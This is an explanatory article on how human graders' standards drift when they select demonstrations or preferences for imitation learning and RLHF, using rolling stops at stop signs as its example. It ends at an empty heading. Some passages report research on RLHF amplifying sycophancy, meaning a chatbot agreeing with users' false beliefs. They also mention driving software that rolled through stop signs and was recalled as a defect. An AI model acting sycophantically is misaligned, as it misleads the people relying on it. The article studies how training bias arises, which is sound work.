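# Label drift when human graders decide which demonstrations count as good

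## How people choose the demonstrations a model learns from

Many AI systems learn by copying recorded examples of behaviour that people have marked as good. Researchers call this imitation learning and use it to train driving software, robot arms and chatbots. How such a system behaves depends partly on how strict the graders who marked the examples were. Suppose a grader at a company that makes driving software watches a clip of a car approaching a junction with a stop sign. No other cars or pedestrians are nearby, and the car slows to walking pace and rolls through. The grader has to decide whether the driver handled the junction well.

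On paper, a rolling stop does not count as a stop in California. Under *Section 22450* of the California Vehicle Code (2024), a driver "shall stop at a limit line", and San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, tells people who count compliance to record a car that slows without stopping as non-compliant. Drivers often make rolling stops anyway. In *Strategy and safety at stop intersections in older adults*, Basulto-Elias, Hallmark and colleagues (2023) coded 2,596 approaches to stop signs by 68 drivers in Omaha. They counted a full stop when the car's speed near the line fell to about zero, and a rolling stop when the driver clearly braked but kept moving at under five miles an hour. Only 960 approaches ended in a full stop, and in 12 the car went through faster than five miles an hour, which leaves 1,624 rolling stops, or 63% of the total.

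These drivers were aged 65 to 90, and some had mild cognitive impairment, so the share may be different for other drivers. Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*, reported that Tesla's head of driver-assistance software said only 0.5% of people actually stop. Different roads and drivers may explain some of the gap between 0.5% and Omaha's 37%, but some of it probably comes from where each analyst drew the line between stopping and nearly stopping, a line that graders also have to draw.

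### From recordings to a policy

The clip becomes a demonstration once engineers use it as an example for a model to copy. The trained system's policy is its way of choosing an action in each situation. In behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, engineers split each demonstration into pairs of a situation and the action the person took there. They then adjust the model to make those actions as probable as possible by minimising the sum of −log π(a|s) over all the pairs, where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), demonstrations are appealing because they capture behaviour that is hard to specify, such as how firmly to grasp a wet cup. They also capture people's faults, such as rolling stops, equally well.

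*Learning from the Best* (Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui, 2026) points out that plain behaviour cloning gives every demonstration the same weight, although real datasets mix the work of skilled and unskilled operators. The usual remedy is filtered imitation, which discards the poor demonstrations and clones the rest. The training objective is still a sum over examples, but each term is multiplied by a factor g, which is 1 if the example passed the filter and 0 if it failed. If a person does the filtering, their opinion of rolling stops, for example, affects training only through these values of g.

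Demonstrations can also be filtered by a numerical score. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes keeping only the top few per cent of demonstrations by reward. In *RynnValue* (2026), a model scores how far a robot has got with its task, and training drops the stretches with no forward progress. Fatigue and boredom don't affect either filter, but somebody has to decide what the score rewards, and a measure of task progress may not account for traffic law.

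Where no such score exists, people judge the demonstrations. Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, describe methods in which a person marks some demonstrations as "expert", or grades a few of them on a scale, and an algorithm extends those judgements to the unlabelled rest. They call the person's task time-consuming and subjective. Lenient grades on a handful of demonstrations can also lead the algorithm to overrate thousands that nobody watched.

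### Where a human verdict enters training

The most direct way for people to influence what a model learns is to select its demonstrations. This works like a threshold because each clip is either included or left out. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page of evidence for European regulators, describes a neural network that learns to imitate "high quality and safe driving from humans". For that to be true, someone or something must have separated high-quality driving from the rest.

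Graders can also score several possible responses to the same situation, such as stopping fully, rolling at three miles an hour, or rolling at eight. The model then learns to favour responses with higher scores. A lenient grader, one who tends to accept what other graders or the same grader earlier would reject, gives the full stop and the slow roll closer scores. This changes the training signal even if no clip goes from rejected to accepted.

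Chatbot developers rely heavily on graders who read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developers use many of these choices to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an output. They then train the chatbot to produce outputs to which the reward model gives high scores. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Comparing demonstrations in pairs protects against general leniency, but not against leniency about a particular rule. A grader who has become equally relaxed about everything will still pick the same winner from each pair, because the extra generosity applies to both demonstrations. But a grader who has become relaxed about requiring cars to stop fully may start to prefer a smooth rolling stop to a slightly jerky full stop.

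### What drifts, and why

The standard is how good an example must be, or how closely it must follow the rules, for a grader to accept it in practice. Label drift is a change in that standard while the label's name and written definition stay the same. For example, the instructions still define "handled well" the same way, but graders now apply it to drives they would not have accepted in March.

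Machine-learning engineers also use "label drift" for a change in how often each label occurs, which can happen even when graders keep the same standard. Both kinds of drift can produce the same acceptance rate. Suppose 40 of every 100 clips show full stops and 60 show rolling stops, and graders accept all the full stops and a fifth of the rolling ones, for a total of 52 clips. If the company starts collecting clips in a town with more careful drivers, where 55 show full stops and 45 show rolling ones, graders using the same standard accept 64. But they would also accept 64 of the original clips if they began passing two in five rolling stops. Because the acceptance rate is the same in both cases, the company has to have the graders judge the old clips again to find out whether their standard changed.

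The meaning of a label can change when the group of graders changes, even if no grader's own judgement shifts. In one round of *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new grader joined two who had worked on earlier rounds. Exact agreement on whether a text contained stigma fell to 0.39, compared with 0.66 across all rounds, and the new grader's agreement with each of the other two was barely above chance.

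A single grader's standards can also change over time. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, repeats a warning from the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff that people tend to relax their standards when tired. Experience might make a grader stricter, or it might get them used to things that once looked alarming.

Incentives such as pay, deadlines and a manager's apparent priorities may also affect how graders label demonstrations. Former labelling staff at Tesla told Reuters (2026) that clips regularly showed the company's cars speeding and that engineers and others above them treated this as a low-priority problem. It is unclear from their account whether anyone labelled speeding clips differently as a result. But a grader could plausibly learn from such signals which breaches are worth marking, even if the guidelines stayed the same.

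### Error, disagreement and tolerated rule-bending

Graders could accept a clip of a rolling stop for different reasons. One might glance away and miss that the wheels never stopped turning. Careless errors like this tend to average out if enough people grade the clip. Another might see the roll but decide that "handled well" means safe and smooth, which is an honest disagreement about what the label means. Even a single grader can interpret the same thing differently at different times. *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a single-grader project on the grammar of medieval Latin documents, reports two word sequences that the grader had analyzed differently on different occasions. In both cases the differences reflected defensible choices rather than slips; one word had been marked once as a noun and once as an adverb.

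A grader may know that the instructions require a full stop, see that the driver did not make one, and accept the clip anyway because everybody drives like that. This is tolerated rule-bending, a breach of a stated rule that graders notice, or could notice, and still accept. It matters for training because, unlike careless errors, these mistakes all point in the same direction if most graders share the habit, so averaging their labels does not reduce the bias.

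Methods for cleaning up imperfect demonstrations do not obviously help either. Sagheb and Losey model a flawed demonstration as the action the person meant to show plus some error, and try to recover the intended action. That suits a teacher whose hand slips on the joystick, but a driver who rolls through a stop sign usually meant to. They note that a rival approach, copying the most common action in the data, fails when most of the data is not expert behaviour. In the Omaha recordings, the most common action was the rolling stop, so this approach would copy it.

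Who tolerates a behaviour also matters. In 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 vehicles whose software could roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles an hour if it detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby and several other conditions held. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed with the US road-safety regulator, lists the feature as a defect. The recall shows a company accepting, and then giving up, almost exactly the behaviour in the grader's clip, though it isn't an example of grader drift because the feature's designers had specified the conditions.

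Some rule-bending is right. A driver who swerves over a solid line to avoid a child has done well, and a policy that had learned never to cross the line would be worse. Often the law already allows for this. In the British traffic-sign rules, *The significance of particular signs in Schedule 9* lets a vehicle cross a continuous white line if that is safe and necessary to avoid an accident, so the swerve is legal. The same rules require every vehicle to stop at a stop sign, even on an empty road. But where the drafters did not foresee the emergency, a grader who accepts the swerve is right to tolerate a breach. A rise in accepted breaches is therefore weak evidence of falling quality until someone checks which breaches they are. An "accept" alone doesn't show whether a breach was justified, but a short written reason beside it would often be enough to tell.

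### What agreement statistics can and cannot detect

Companies and researchers usually check their graders by looking at whether they agree with one another. Percentage agreement, or raw agreement, is the share of items that two graders label the same way. For example, suppose two graders judge 100 clips. They both accept 85, both reject 5, and disagree on the other 10, with each accepting 5 that the other rejects. Their raw agreement is 90 out of 100, or 0.90.

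That sounds better than it is. Each grader accepts 90 clips in all, and two people who accepted nine clips in ten at random, without watching any of them, would often agree by luck. They would both accept with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both reject with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which makes chance agreement 0.82. Cohen's kappa, for which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard formula, corrects for this:

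κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The guide treats values above 0.6 as acceptable and above 0.8 as strong, so these two graders are below the acceptable level even though they agree on nine clips in ten.

Both graders could then relax their standards, so that each accepts the five clips that only the other used to accept. If their other decisions stayed the same, they would agree on every clip, and kappa would rise from 0.44 to 1. Anyone watching only kappa would think that quality had improved.

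Kappa can also stay exactly the same when both graders' standards change. For example, a stricter pair might both accept 35 clips, both reject 55 and split on 10, again five each way. Twenty of the clips they both reject are rolling stops, and over some months both graders start accepting all twenty.

| Two graders, 100 clips | Both accept | Both reject | Split | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
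|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 85 | 5 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| First pair, after relaxing | 95 | 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.905 | 1.00 |
| Strict pair | 35 | 55 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Strict pair, after accepting 20 rolling stops | 55 | 35 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

The strict pair's kappa is 0.79 before and after, although each grader's acceptances have gone from 40 to 60. The formula compares the graders with each other. Neither the written rule nor last spring's labels appear anywhere in it. (Joint loosening can push kappa down as well, if it leaves so few rejections that chance agreement gets very high.)

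Human graders' standards sometimes shift together. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two people rescored 250 texts for subjectivity. Their new scores correlated at 0.678 with each other, but only at 0.579 and 0.419 with their own earlier scores. They had not necessarily become more lenient, and the second set of scores may well have been better. But their agreement with each other was a poor measure of how much both had changed their scoring.

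Measuring a grader's drift requires repeat agreement, which is how often one person gives the same item the same label on two occasions. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) measured it by comparing each grader's earlier and later labels for the same texts. Repeat agreement is separate from agreement between graders, and one can be high while the other is low. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), each grader applied a steady but somewhat different standard when rating how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When graders rated a pair again after a long delay, no rating moved by more than a point. Different graders were within a point of each other only about four times in five, and their chance-corrected agreement ranged from 0.33 to 0.61.

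High repeat agreement can also hide drift. If one of the strict pair relabels the original 100 clips after becoming more lenient, 80 labels stay the same and 20 change. Kappa between the old and new labels is 0.62, which is usually considered acceptable. But all 20 changes are from reject to accept, which shows that the grader's standard has drifted.

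## How a looser standard changes the policy that is trained

Suppose a company has 1,000 recorded drives for a model to copy, and 100 of them show a car reaching a stop sign with nobody else around. The driver rolls through in 70 of those, a slightly higher share than in the Omaha recordings, and stops in the other 30. The remaining 900 drives are all lawful. Graders accept 10% of rolling stops and 95% of lawful drives, rejecting a few for things like harsh braking. At the empty stop signs, they accept an average of 7 rolling stops and 28.5 full stops, so about 20% of the accepted drives there show a rolling stop.

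If the graders relax about this one rule until they accept 60% of rolling stops, they let through 42 rolls and the same 28.5 full stops. Now about 60% of the accepted clips at empty stop signs show a roll. The general rule is easiest to write in odds:

odds of a roll among accepted clips = odds of a roll among recorded clips × (acceptance rate for rolls / acceptance rate for full stops)

The recorded odds are 70 to 30 in favor of rolls, or 2.33. Accepting 60% of rolls instead of 10% multiplies the odds by six, and rolls become the majority once graders accept more than about 41% of them. Engineers sometimes weight demonstrations by quality instead of discarding the bad ones, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* describes. The same formula then works with average weights in place of acceptance rates.

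A general audit could easily miss the increase in rolling stops. Their share of the whole accepted set rises from about 0.8% to 4.5%, because the 855 accepted clips from other situations haven't changed. An auditor who pulls 50 accepted clips at random after the change should expect to see about two rolling stops, and has roughly a one-in-three chance of seeing one or none. An auditor who has also relaxed about rolling stops won't record even those as faults. A sample of 50 accepted clips from empty stop signs alone would contain about 30 rolling stops instead of 10, which is hard to overlook, but an auditor would have to think of checking stop signs separately.

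### Three ways to learn from the same clips

How much the car's behaviour changes depends on how its software turns a mixture of demonstrated actions into one action. Plain behaviour cloning trains the software to reproduce the mixture. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), a paper on training language models, shows that fine-tuning on positively rewarded examples fits the model to the original data reweighted by reward. With a plain accept-or-reject filter, the reweighted data is the 60:40 mix above. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) gives the equivalent result for robots. With unlimited data, the loss is lowest when the policy's probabilities match the demonstrations. Software that draws its actions from those probabilities would roll through 60% of empty stop signs, up from 20%.

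Other software always takes the most probable action. The driving model *Apollo World* (2026), for example, picks the most probable motion for each agent at every step of one of its training stages. A car that chose between rolling and stopping this way would never roll under the strict graders and always roll under the lenient ones. Relaxing the standard from 10% to 40% would have no effect, and the whole change would happen between 40% and 42%. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of indistinguishable photos of health workers, with twice as many labelled "nurse" as "doctor". A classifier that picks the more likely label calls all of them nurses, while one that samples calls two-thirds of them nurses.

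Some methods for cleaning up bad demonstrations depend on a similar majority. *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* (2020) assumes that experts produced more than half of the data. After the graders relax their standard, this assumption is false at empty stop signs, even though more than 95% of all accepted clips are still lawful.

A third kind of learner predicts a speed or a path by minimising squared error, so it predicts the average of the demonstrations. If the rolling drivers cross the line at four miles an hour and the others at zero, this car crosses at 0.8 miles an hour under the strict graders and at 2.4 under the lenient ones, though nobody in the data drove at either speed. The car runs every empty stop sign under both standards, so a count of violations would show no drift. *Autoregressive End-to-End Planning with Time-Invariant Spatial Alignment and Multi-Objective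 Policy Refinement* (2025) attributes this averaging to all regression-based driving planners and warns that the average of two valid paths may be unsafe.

| What the learner does | Graders accept 10% of rolls | Graders accept 60% of rolls |
|---|---|---|
| Samples in proportion | Rolls 20% of the time | Rolls 60% of the time |
| Picks the commonest action | Never rolls | Always rolls |
| Averages the speeds | Crosses at 0.8 mph every time | Crosses at 2.4 mph every time |

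These results assume that the model cannot distinguish between junctions. If drivers mostly roll where the view is clear and stop where a hedge blocks it, a model that can detect the hedge will learn both behaviours. As the standard loosens, the most common action will then change from stopping to rolling at some junctions before others. The way a planner scores paths may also affect whether the car stops. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) describes planners that score many candidate paths and choose the best, where the score can include adherence to traffic rules as well as closeness to human driving. If the traffic-rule term had enough weight, it would make the car stop regardless of which demonstrations the graders had accepted.

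A policy meant to sample from the demonstrated actions can also fail to reproduce their mix. Datres and colleagues show that some policies built to represent several actions lose some of them if training regularises them too strongly. Others, which turn random noise smoothly into actions, must switch very sharply between two distinct actions or they sometimes produce something in between, so a driving policy might creep past a stop sign instead of stopping or rolling through. On standard simulated robot tasks, the researchers found few situations with several distinct demonstrated actions, and simple regression remained competitive. An empty stop sign differs from most situations in those tasks because some drivers stop and others roll through.

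Finally, the table shows only the speeds that a policy would learn from the training data at the line. A real car might behave differently by the time it got there, because small errors change what the car sees next, and its later decisions depend on that. *Lao Siji* (2026), a project that adapts the driver-assistance software openpilot, found that the shipped model's plan decayed towards a stop when the model's own driving determined what it saw next.

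### Why more graders may not help

A company might hope to fix lenient grading by having several people judge each clip and taking the majority verdict. If three graders each get 20% of clips wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them slip on the same clip:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

If three graders each mislabel 20% of clips and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is wrong 10.4% of the time. With five graders, the error rate falls to about 5.8%. But if all the graders make their mistakes on the same clips, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, the same as a single grader.

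Majority voting pushes the result further towards what the typical grader already does, so it doesn't help if most graders are wrong about a particular kind of clip, even when they judge independently. Suppose each grader independently accepts 60% of rolling stops. A majority of three then accepts about 65% of them, and a majority of five about 68%. With the strict graders, who each accept 10%, a majority of three accepts only 3%.

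A feature of a clip, such as a completely empty road, may affect every grader's chance of judging it correctly. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the general result that a growing panel's error rate approaches the share of cases in which that chance is below one half. If correlation between graders never pushes their accuracy below one half, it only slows the panel's improvement.

It can slow it down a lot, though. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, models each judge's score as true quality plus a lasting bias plus noise that changes from one judgement to the next. The number of independent judges that k judges are worth, for the purpose of removing bias, is

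k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between their biases. Twelve judges trained so alike that ρ is 0.9 are worth 1.1 judges. Meanwhile their averaged noise falls to 0.29 of one person's, so their scores look much more reliable while staying almost as biased. Even this formula leaves out any bias that every available grader shares.

Nobody appears to have measured how often people grading drives make the same mistakes, but this has been measured for language models used as judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models was worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

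Graders can make the same mistake without sharing a habit, because they all watch the same clip. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that the classical theorem about majority votes wrongly assumes that each juror has separate access to the truth. If the camera can't show whether the wheels stopped, a hundred graders can't tell any better than three. When judges agree, *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels made by people and AI, therefore allows for either a correct label or a shared bias, and it updates its estimate of both as more judgements come in.

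### When the standard depends on the grader's state

In RLHF, a change in graders' standard enters training through the reward model. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) explains how this could happen, starting with the Bradley–Terry model, the usual formula for turning scores into choices. In this model, a grader prefers output y to output y′ with probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where r is how good each output seems to the grader and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference into a probability.

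They then let r depend on the grader's state, s, which includes mood and attention. The reward model has no record of that state. It gets only the pooled choices, so it fits their average:

p(y preferred to y′) = average over s of σ(r(y|s) − r(y′|s))

If graders' states vary at random around a stable average, their effects fade as labels accumulate, but the effect of a lasting shift remains. Suppose 20% of labels come from graders in a changed state that makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer y. The overall share of labels preferring y then rises by 0.20 × 0.15, or three percentage points, for example from 50% to 53%.

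The shift happens even if the graders' judgements are independent. Correlation between them makes it harder to estimate, but not larger. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustrations, 1,000 graders work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. Together they provide about as much information as 48 independent graders, but their average is still off by the same three points.

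The paper hypothesises that graders who spend long periods on distressing material might start to favour answers that comfort and validate the user. It proposes an audit to test this but presents no data on graders. Its numbers are illustrative, and most of the public evidence on psychological strain comes from content moderation, with little from people who rank chatbot answers. An auditor would check whether graders' preferences drift with time on the task or with recent exposure to upsetting prompts. Stable preferences, after allowing for changes in topic, model version and instructions, would count against the hypothesis. The most direct test requires AI companies' records of individual graders.

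The averaging also doesn't weight strong and weak preferences as an average of graders' values would. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study hidden context, which is anything that affects a grader's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the grader is or what day it is. They prove that standard reward learning ranks outputs by how often they beat the alternatives, a rule known in voting theory as the Borda count, rather than by their average value to the graders.

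Graders might be relaxed for 60% of comparisons and find a rolling stop one point better than a full stop. For the other 40%, they might be alert and find it five points worse. The rolling stop would then be 1.4 points worse on average. But if graders always pick whichever they prefer at the time, the rolling stop wins 60% of comparisons and gets the higher reward. If their choices instead follow the Bradley–Terry model, which gives strong preferences more influence, the rolling stop wins about 44%. That still overstates its quality, since graders who always found it 1.4 points worse would choose it only about 20% of the time.

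### How optimisation enlarges a small bias

A three-point shift in graders' choices sounds minor. Training can make it much bigger, because the policy is rewarded for moving towards whatever scores higher. In the usual form of RLHF, developers maximise the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. If λ is the strength of that penalty, the ideal result is

new probability of y ∝ starting probability of y × exp(r(y)/λ)

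An error of Δr in the reward difference between two outputs therefore multiplies their odds by exp(Δr/λ). To reproduce a shift from 50% to 53% in graders' choices, the reward difference has to change by log(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. When λ is 1, a policy that would have chosen the two outputs equally often now chooses the favoured one 53% of the time, the same as the graders. When λ is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 3.3 and the policy chooses the favoured output 77% of the time.

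Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this sort of growth occurs. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief, but the mathematics covers any behaviour that an output either has or lacks. If a share p of the starting policy's outputs has the behaviour, training changes that share by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/λ) over outputs with the behaviour, m₀ is the same average over outputs without it, and Z is the average over all outputs. A policy that almost never rolls through stop signs has p close to zero, so a mild bias in favour of rolling has little to work on. A policy cloned from the lenient graders' clips has p at 60% and is much more exposed.

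The direction of the change can also depend on how hard developers optimise. Suppose nine in ten of the policy's rolls are gentle, and graders prefer these to a full stop 55% of the time. The other tenth are alarming, and graders prefer these to a full stop only 1% of the time. The average reward for rolling is then lower than for stopping. Under a strong penalty, with λ at 5, training cuts the odds of rolling by about 2%. Under a weaker penalty, with λ at 1, it raises them by about 10%, because the policy drops the alarming rolls and keeps the gentle ones. A developer who tested only the strong penalty would wrongly expect training under the weaker one to reduce rolling too.

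Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by generating several outputs and keeping the one with the highest score. If the reward model scores every rolling stop above every full stop, by any margin, this method selects a rolling stop whenever the candidates include one. A policy that makes rolling stops 20% of the time would then produce one 59% of the time with four candidates and 97% with sixteen. Real reward models are less consistent. When Shapira and colleagues scored answers to users who held false beliefs, public reward models favoured agreement on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Choosing from more candidates increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest.

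All these formulas assume unlimited comparisons and a policy that reaches the exact optimum. In practice, developers stop training early and reward models make other errors, so the unwanted behaviour could grow less or more than the formulas predict. Developers can subtract a penalty for the behaviour from the reward, and Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops it from increasing. The penalty requires a reliable way to detect the behaviour, which may be feasible for a car crossing a line without stopping but is harder for subtle agreement in a chatbot's answer.

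### When accepted outputs become the next demonstrations

*Post-Training, Finetuning, and Steering* (2026) describes retraining a policy on its own successful attempts as perhaps the most straightforward and widely used way of adapting a robot policy. In driving, according to *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), the RoaD method uses the policy's own drives, guided by an expert, as new demonstrations. If graders tolerate a breach in the policy's own attempts, it could return to the training data as an example to copy.

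Rolling doesn't necessarily become more common when a learner is retrained on its own graded drives. The learner that samples in proportion now rolls through 60% of empty stop signs. If graders are as lenient as before, accepting 60% of the rolls and 95% of the full stops, the odds formula predicts that the next version will roll 48% of the time and the one after that 37%. The rate falls because even these graders accept full stops more often than rolls, and each round of training applies that preference again.

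Rolling spreads only if graders accept it more often than stopping. They might if the policy's full stops were jerky and its rolls smooth. If graders accepted 90% of rolls and 80% of stops, the share of rolls would rise from 60% to about 83% in ten rounds.

The learner that picks the most common action is harder to correct. Once it has switched to rolling through empty stop signs, it produces no full stops there, so stricter filtering can't restore them. Even if the company brought back its strictest graders and had them reject nine rolls in ten, every accepted clip from an empty stop sign would still show a roll.

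Two mathematical studies model such loops over many rounds. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach and colleagues (2024) prove that if people's preferences stay fixed, the average reward rises while its variation collapses. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let the preferences change as well. In each round people choose among several outputs, the model trains on their choices, and their preferences then shift part of the way towards what the new model typically produces. If the model trains only on these choices and one output starts with a large enough lead, the model ends up producing only that output, and people come to prefer it too. Wei and colleagues call this "winner lock-in". In the driving example, if people's standards follow what they see, as this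 model assumes, graders who mostly watched smooth rolls would gradually come to see a smooth roll as good driving, and the 60% and 95% above would change.

Adding outside data in every round can prevent lock-in. Wei and colleagues prove that a large enough share of fixed reference data leads the system to a single stable outcome wherever it starts. Taori and Hashimoto bound the total bias in a similar loop. If each round adds m human-labelled examples and k model-labelled ones, and no model is more than δ further from the truth than its training data, the bias never exceeds δ(m + k)/m. With one human example for every nine from the model, a learner that adds at most one percentage point of error per round drifts by at most ten points. For a learner that turns 60% into "always", δ is at least 40 points, so the limit is at least 400 points and is useless because drift cannot exceed 100.

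Both results depend on the outside data staying the same. New labels from graders whose standard is drifting would carry the drift into each round, and new recordings of ordinary driving would bring back the original 70% rate of rolling stops. The company would need reference data that includes full stops, was chosen under the original standard, and stays fixed while the graders change.

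## Laboratory experiments on how people's standards move

A fixed set of reference clips is worth keeping only if graders' standards move. The clearest evidence that they can comes from laboratory experiments in psychology, where researchers control what people see and check whether they later judge similar items differently. Most of these experiments measure only the judgements, but in one, on rule violations, researchers also trained models on the labels.

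### When breaches become rare

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed Harvard students 1,000 coloured dots, each for half a second, and asked whether each dot was blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue, and about half of the first 200 came from the blue end. That share stayed the same for one group, while for the other it fell in steps to 6% by the last 200 dots.

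The students with the steady mix judged dots the same way at the end as at the beginning. Those who saw blue dots become rare began to call some in-between dots blue that they would have called not blue earlier. Levari and colleagues call this widening of a category as its examples become rare "prevalence-induced concept change." They report the change as a pair of curves and a regression coefficient, so it is hard to say how many percentage points the shift would be in another task. This first version had only 21 usable participants, but the effect appeared in every later version.

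In one version, the students knew in advance that blue dots would become less common, and they still widened their idea of blue. In another, with 91 students, some had instructions to answer the same way if they saw a dot again, and others had the same instructions plus a $10 bonus for each of the five most consistent people. The coefficient for the shift was about 22 with no instructions, 28 with instructions alone and 15 with both. The bonus seems to have helped a bit, but instructions alone did not.

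In the experiment closest to grading, 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 written proposals for scientific studies, with no time limit. Some proposals were ambiguous, such as giving people a plant as a remedy for itching when it actually causes itching. For half the students, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, or roughly two of the last 48. These students became more likely to reject the ambiguous proposals. In a similar experiment with computer-generated faces, people saw more neutral faces as threatening once threatening faces became rare.

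Graders of driving clips might react the same way if the worst clips disappeared from their queue, either because the trained policy had improved or an automatic filter had removed them. They would become stricter about borderline stops, and the company's figures would understate its progress. For example, if true rolling stops fell from 200 to 50 in every 1,000 clips, but the share of other clips that graders wrongly flagged rose from 2% to 10%, the number of flagged clips would fall only from 216 to 145.

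Standards can also loosen. When Levari and colleagues ran the dot experiment in reverse, raising the share of blue dots from 6% to 50%, students became less likely to call in-between dots blue. By analogy, graders who start receiving clips from a town where most drivers roll through stop signs might stop marking the slowest rolls as rolls. This direction matters most for tolerated rule-bending, but Levari and colleagues tested it only with dots and 22 students.

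### Feedback can reverse the effect

Nobody told these students whether their answers were right, and there was no correct point at which purple became blue. Wanyi Lyu, working with Levari and others, later ran the dot task with feedback after every answer, so the experimenters had to choose a boundary. This time, people became less likely to call a given shade blue as blue dots became rare. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, link that result to the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss things that seldom appear. Other researchers have found this effect in radiologists looking for tumours and airport staff looking for weapons.

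People learn from feedback how rare the target is. If they keep answering "no" and hearing that they were right, they learn that "no" is usually correct. Leaning toward "no" can then be sensible. For example, a clip may be filmed from so far away that a grader can't be sure whether the wheels stopped, though what is visible is twice as likely if the car rolled. If half of all clips show rolls, the chance that this one does is 67%. If only 6% do, the chance is 11%, and a grader who wants to be right as often as possible should mark it as a stop.

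Without feedback, graders have only their own answers to go on. A long run of "no" might mean that rolls are rare, or that the grader has been missing them. A grader who suspects the latter will probably start to say "yes" more often.

Lyu and colleagues tested both effects with images of white blood cells. People had to spot blast cells, abnormal cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. Half of the first 120 images in a session showed blast cells, but only a fifth of the next 240 did. Each person did one session with feedback and one without. The researchers then calculated the criterion, a standard measure of how far someone leans towards answering "no":

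c = −(z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)) / 2

Here the hit rate is the share of blast cells a person catches, the false-alarm rate is the share of normal cells they wrongly flag, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A score of zero means the person doesn't lean toward either answer. A person who caught half the blast cells and wrongly flagged about 4% of the normal ones would score roughly 0.9.

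With feedback, novices became more inclined to answer "no" once blast cells became rare. The 12 novices who had their feedback session first then carried this caution into the session without feedback. Their criterion averaged 0.89 while half of the cells were blast cells, and it had not fallen by the end of those 120 images. A grading project that trains people on clips with known answers and then leaves them to work alone may produce similar carry-over, especially if the training clips contain few breaches.

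In that session without feedback, the novices' criterion barely changed when blast cells became rare, so they did not show the widening that Levari and colleagues found. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, found only a weak, statistically insignificant sign of the widening without feedback, though it replicated the low-prevalence effect with feedback. Studies that asked people whether two photographs showed the same face have also had mixed results. Lyu and colleagues note that the widening is robust for colours and sounds, which have no clear boundary, and less consistent where the standard is clearer. No study has tested that difference systematically. If it holds, the mix of clips should affect graders' judgements of whether a drive was "smooth" more than their judgements of whether its wheels stopped.

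| How the mix of clips changes | Likely effect without feedback | Likely effect with feedback on each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches become rarer | Graders flag more borderline clips | Graders flag fewer borderline clips |
| Breaches become commoner | Graders flag fewer borderline clips | Graders flag more borderline clips |

Feedback that emphasises one kind of error can also shift people's standards. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis, describes a breast-screening experiment in which exaggerated feedback about missed cancers led people to flag too many images, even though cancers were rare. Graders might therefore become stricter if a reviewer sends back only the clips they wrongly accepted, and more lenient if the reviewer sends back only those they wrongly rejected.

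Most grading probably falls between the two columns of the table. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals checking for fake IDs, points out that feedback on every decision would be impossible in real screening, because nobody would need a screener if the right answers were already known. The same is true of most driving clips. A company can mix in some clips with agreed answers, but the feedback will reflect the standard of whoever set those answers. If that person has become relaxed about rolling stops, the feedback will teach the graders to be relaxed about them too.

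### When each breach is slightly worse than the last

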